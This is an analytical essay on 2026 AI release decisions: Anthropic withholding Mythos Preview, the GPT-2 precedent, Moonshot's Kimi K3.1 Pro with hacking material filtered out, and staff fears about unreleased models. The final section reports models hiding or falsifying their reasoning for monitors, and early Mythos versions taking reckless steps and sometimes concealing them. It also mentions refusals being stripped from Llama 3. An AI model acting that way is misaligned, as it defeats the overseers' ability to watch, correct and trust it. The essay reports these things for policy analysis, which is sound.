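Some of the strongest evidence came after the decision. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is usually measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to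 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk. Anthropic could not have relied on this result in April, but the result confirmed that the model could find flaws in mathematics that specialists had checked, as well as in careless programming.

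Neither company could show how criminals would behave. Anthropic had good evidence that its model could produce attacks, but it had to guess how many people would use them and how quickly defenders would respond.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm that discredits later ones

The case for dismissing Anthropic's warning is that its leaders had raised a false alarm before. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in 2019 and then published it, and most of the harms it had listed did not appear until much better models existed. Amodei was at OpenAI then, and seven years later Anthropic withheld Mythos and got similar headlines. A summary on Feedbagel, *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, describes Mythos as "touted as too dangerous for public release".

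This argument is much stronger as a point about incentives than as a claim that people who were wrong once will be wrong again. A warning is informative only if the developer would be less likely to give it about a harmless model. But warnings can bring attention, customers and political influence, and a developer may lose little if a warning proves false. Zachary Lipton complained in 2019 that OpenAI sought attention this way. Anthropic also planned to charge its partners for the model, and it asked the public to accept findings, most of which it could not disclose.

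A standard rule of probability shows how much a warning should count:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is harmless)

A developer's reputation for false alarms affects how much its warnings should change a listener's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its developer would certainly warn about a dangerous model. If the developer also warns about every harmless model, a warning leaves the listener's estimate at 20%. If it warns about half of the harmless models, a warning raises the estimate to 33%, and if it warns about one in ten, to 71%.

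A listener estimating that reputation has to count both a developer's false alarms and the harmless models it released without an alarm. GPT-2 was only one case, and it came from a different company. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic had published a system card without putting the model on general sale, so the company did not habitually withhold its products. Amodei also said that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the warning hurt the company's competitive position, and a company is less likely to accept that harm over a harmless model. That is Amodei's estimate, though, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic gained from the publicity.

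Calling GPT-2 a false alarm also makes OpenAI sound more certain than it was. OpenAI said only that it was unsure, and a lack of harm afterwards does not make that statement false.

A developer's reputation matters most when listeners have no other evidence, and in 2026 they had some. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, a widely used video program, repaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and those repairs are evidence whatever anyone thinks of Amodei. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". GPT-2 did not cause a wave of fake news, but that does not help anyone predict whether a different model can break into a computer.

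The sceptics have a stronger case about the flaws that Anthropic could not yet describe, because the public had to rely on the company and on contractors it paid. In the fable, however, the boy's last warning is true, and the villagers lose their sheep because they judge the warning only by his record.

### What the restriction achieved

Anthropic's delay gave defenders a chance to fix software flaws, whereas in 2019 companies had no comparable way to make readers less gullible. But by 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, according to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor. Even if all 97 repairs came after 7 April, that is about two a day. At that rate, the other 1,499 would take nearly two years.

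Most of the known flaws were therefore probably still unfixed when Fable 5 went on sale 18 days later. By then Anthropic was relying more on Fable's safeguards than on repairs to protect the public. The delay gave time for repairs, and Anthropic also used it to build the safeguards.

Nobody can count the attacks that the repairs prevented, because nobody knows which flaws criminals would have found. There appears to be no public record of an Anthropic partner using Mythos Preview in an attack. But the controls may have been incomplete, as Feedbagel also carries a headline reporting that unauthorised users gained access to the model. The summary does not describe what they did with it.

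The restriction put defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage. Anthropic let maintainers of free software apply for access, and it later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But some of the world's richest companies still got the model before small software firms could. Academics had made a similar complaint about GPT-2, when reporters tried the full model before researchers could.

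Rivals took about six months to catch up. In October 2026, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin reported. This fits an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by The Decoder, that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

The full-size GPT-2 was also out of public reach for about six months, but two master's students copied it with free computing from Google, while matching Mythos took a developer that could train one of the world's strongest models. During its six months, Anthropic's restriction therefore kept comparable abilities from many more people than OpenAI's had, including most criminals and probably some governments.

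Selling Fable may have helped rivals catch up. According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training an earlier model, Kimi K3, on Fable's best answers, a practice called distillation. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, just over five weeks after Fable went on sale, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly. The accusation remains unproven, but if it is true, holding Mythos back had also delayed distillation.

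### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published its model under much the same conditions as Meta did Llama 3, since it could not recall the weights and similar models were already available. The difference was how well its model could hack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. The company offered hosted access on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that they became public that day. The 12-day gap resembled a very short staged release, but Moonshot had promised the weights before it could learn anything from hosted access.

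Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
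| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a criminal who will accept any vulnerable target would need only about 12% more attempts. The average number of attempts per success, which is 1 divided by the success rate, rises from 1.10 to 1.23. The cuts would do more to protect a particular target if its flaws were among those that the released model can't exploit. But someone who runs the weights privately can keep trying without a provider noticing the failures.

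The released model also solved nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or a sixth.

Anthropic's experience suggests why the cuts had so little effect. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, and that its ability to do so came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Moonshot had improved the same skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Even if a developer removes examples of attacks, a model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it will often understand how to attack it too.

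Removing knowledge from K3.1 Pro should last longer than training it to refuse. Researchers removed refusals from Llama 3 with a simple calculation and no retraining, whereas restoring K3.1 Pro's missing knowledge requires collecting suitable material and training the model on it. The model's size makes this expensive. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up about 5,600 gigabytes, nearly seven times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

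But only one group has to pay for that training, since it can then publish the altered model. Moonshot's two scores do not show how much work the training would take, or whether the altered model could score above 90.5%. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous. A similar test of K3.1 Pro would reveal more about the lasting value of the cuts than the fall from 90.5% to 81% does.

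Moonshot's decision is easiest to justify when K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's model. K3.1 Pro would have led the open models in this comparison if it had scored 90.5%, but it scored 81%, behind a DeepSeek model that people could already download. The release therefore added little risk compared with DeepSeek's model, but a great deal compared with K3, whose weights Moonshot had published about three months earlier, in July. This is the "boiling frog" effect, much faster than in 2024. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a difficult test of hacking. Anthropic reported 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, although laboratories do not all use the same tasks from that test.

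Publishing K3.1 Pro had benefits that Anthropic's restriction did not. A small company can search its own code with the model without applying for access or sending the code to an outside provider. Moonshot also disclosed the score of the version it did not publish, which lets outsiders see how little the cuts removed. But the UK institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and that warning applies to the filtered version too. By early December the weights had been public for only a month, too short a time for a lack of known attacks to be reassuring.

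### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view, so the report is good evidence of serious disagreement but not of what most staff think.

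As well as worrying about criminals, these employees feared that the models themselves would evade control. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding such a model from customers does not solve the problem of control, because the developer's own staff still use it.

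Anthropic had already seen a mild form of the problem with Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use the first version widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Even so, early versions occasionally took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to conceal them.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills said companies might also keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products made with them, in fields such as science and mathematics. That would reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it would also leave a few companies with much stronger AI than anyone else, which Zuckerberg said he feared when he published Llama 3. His argument is stronger against such a permanent restriction than against the nine weeks between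 the announcement of Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5.
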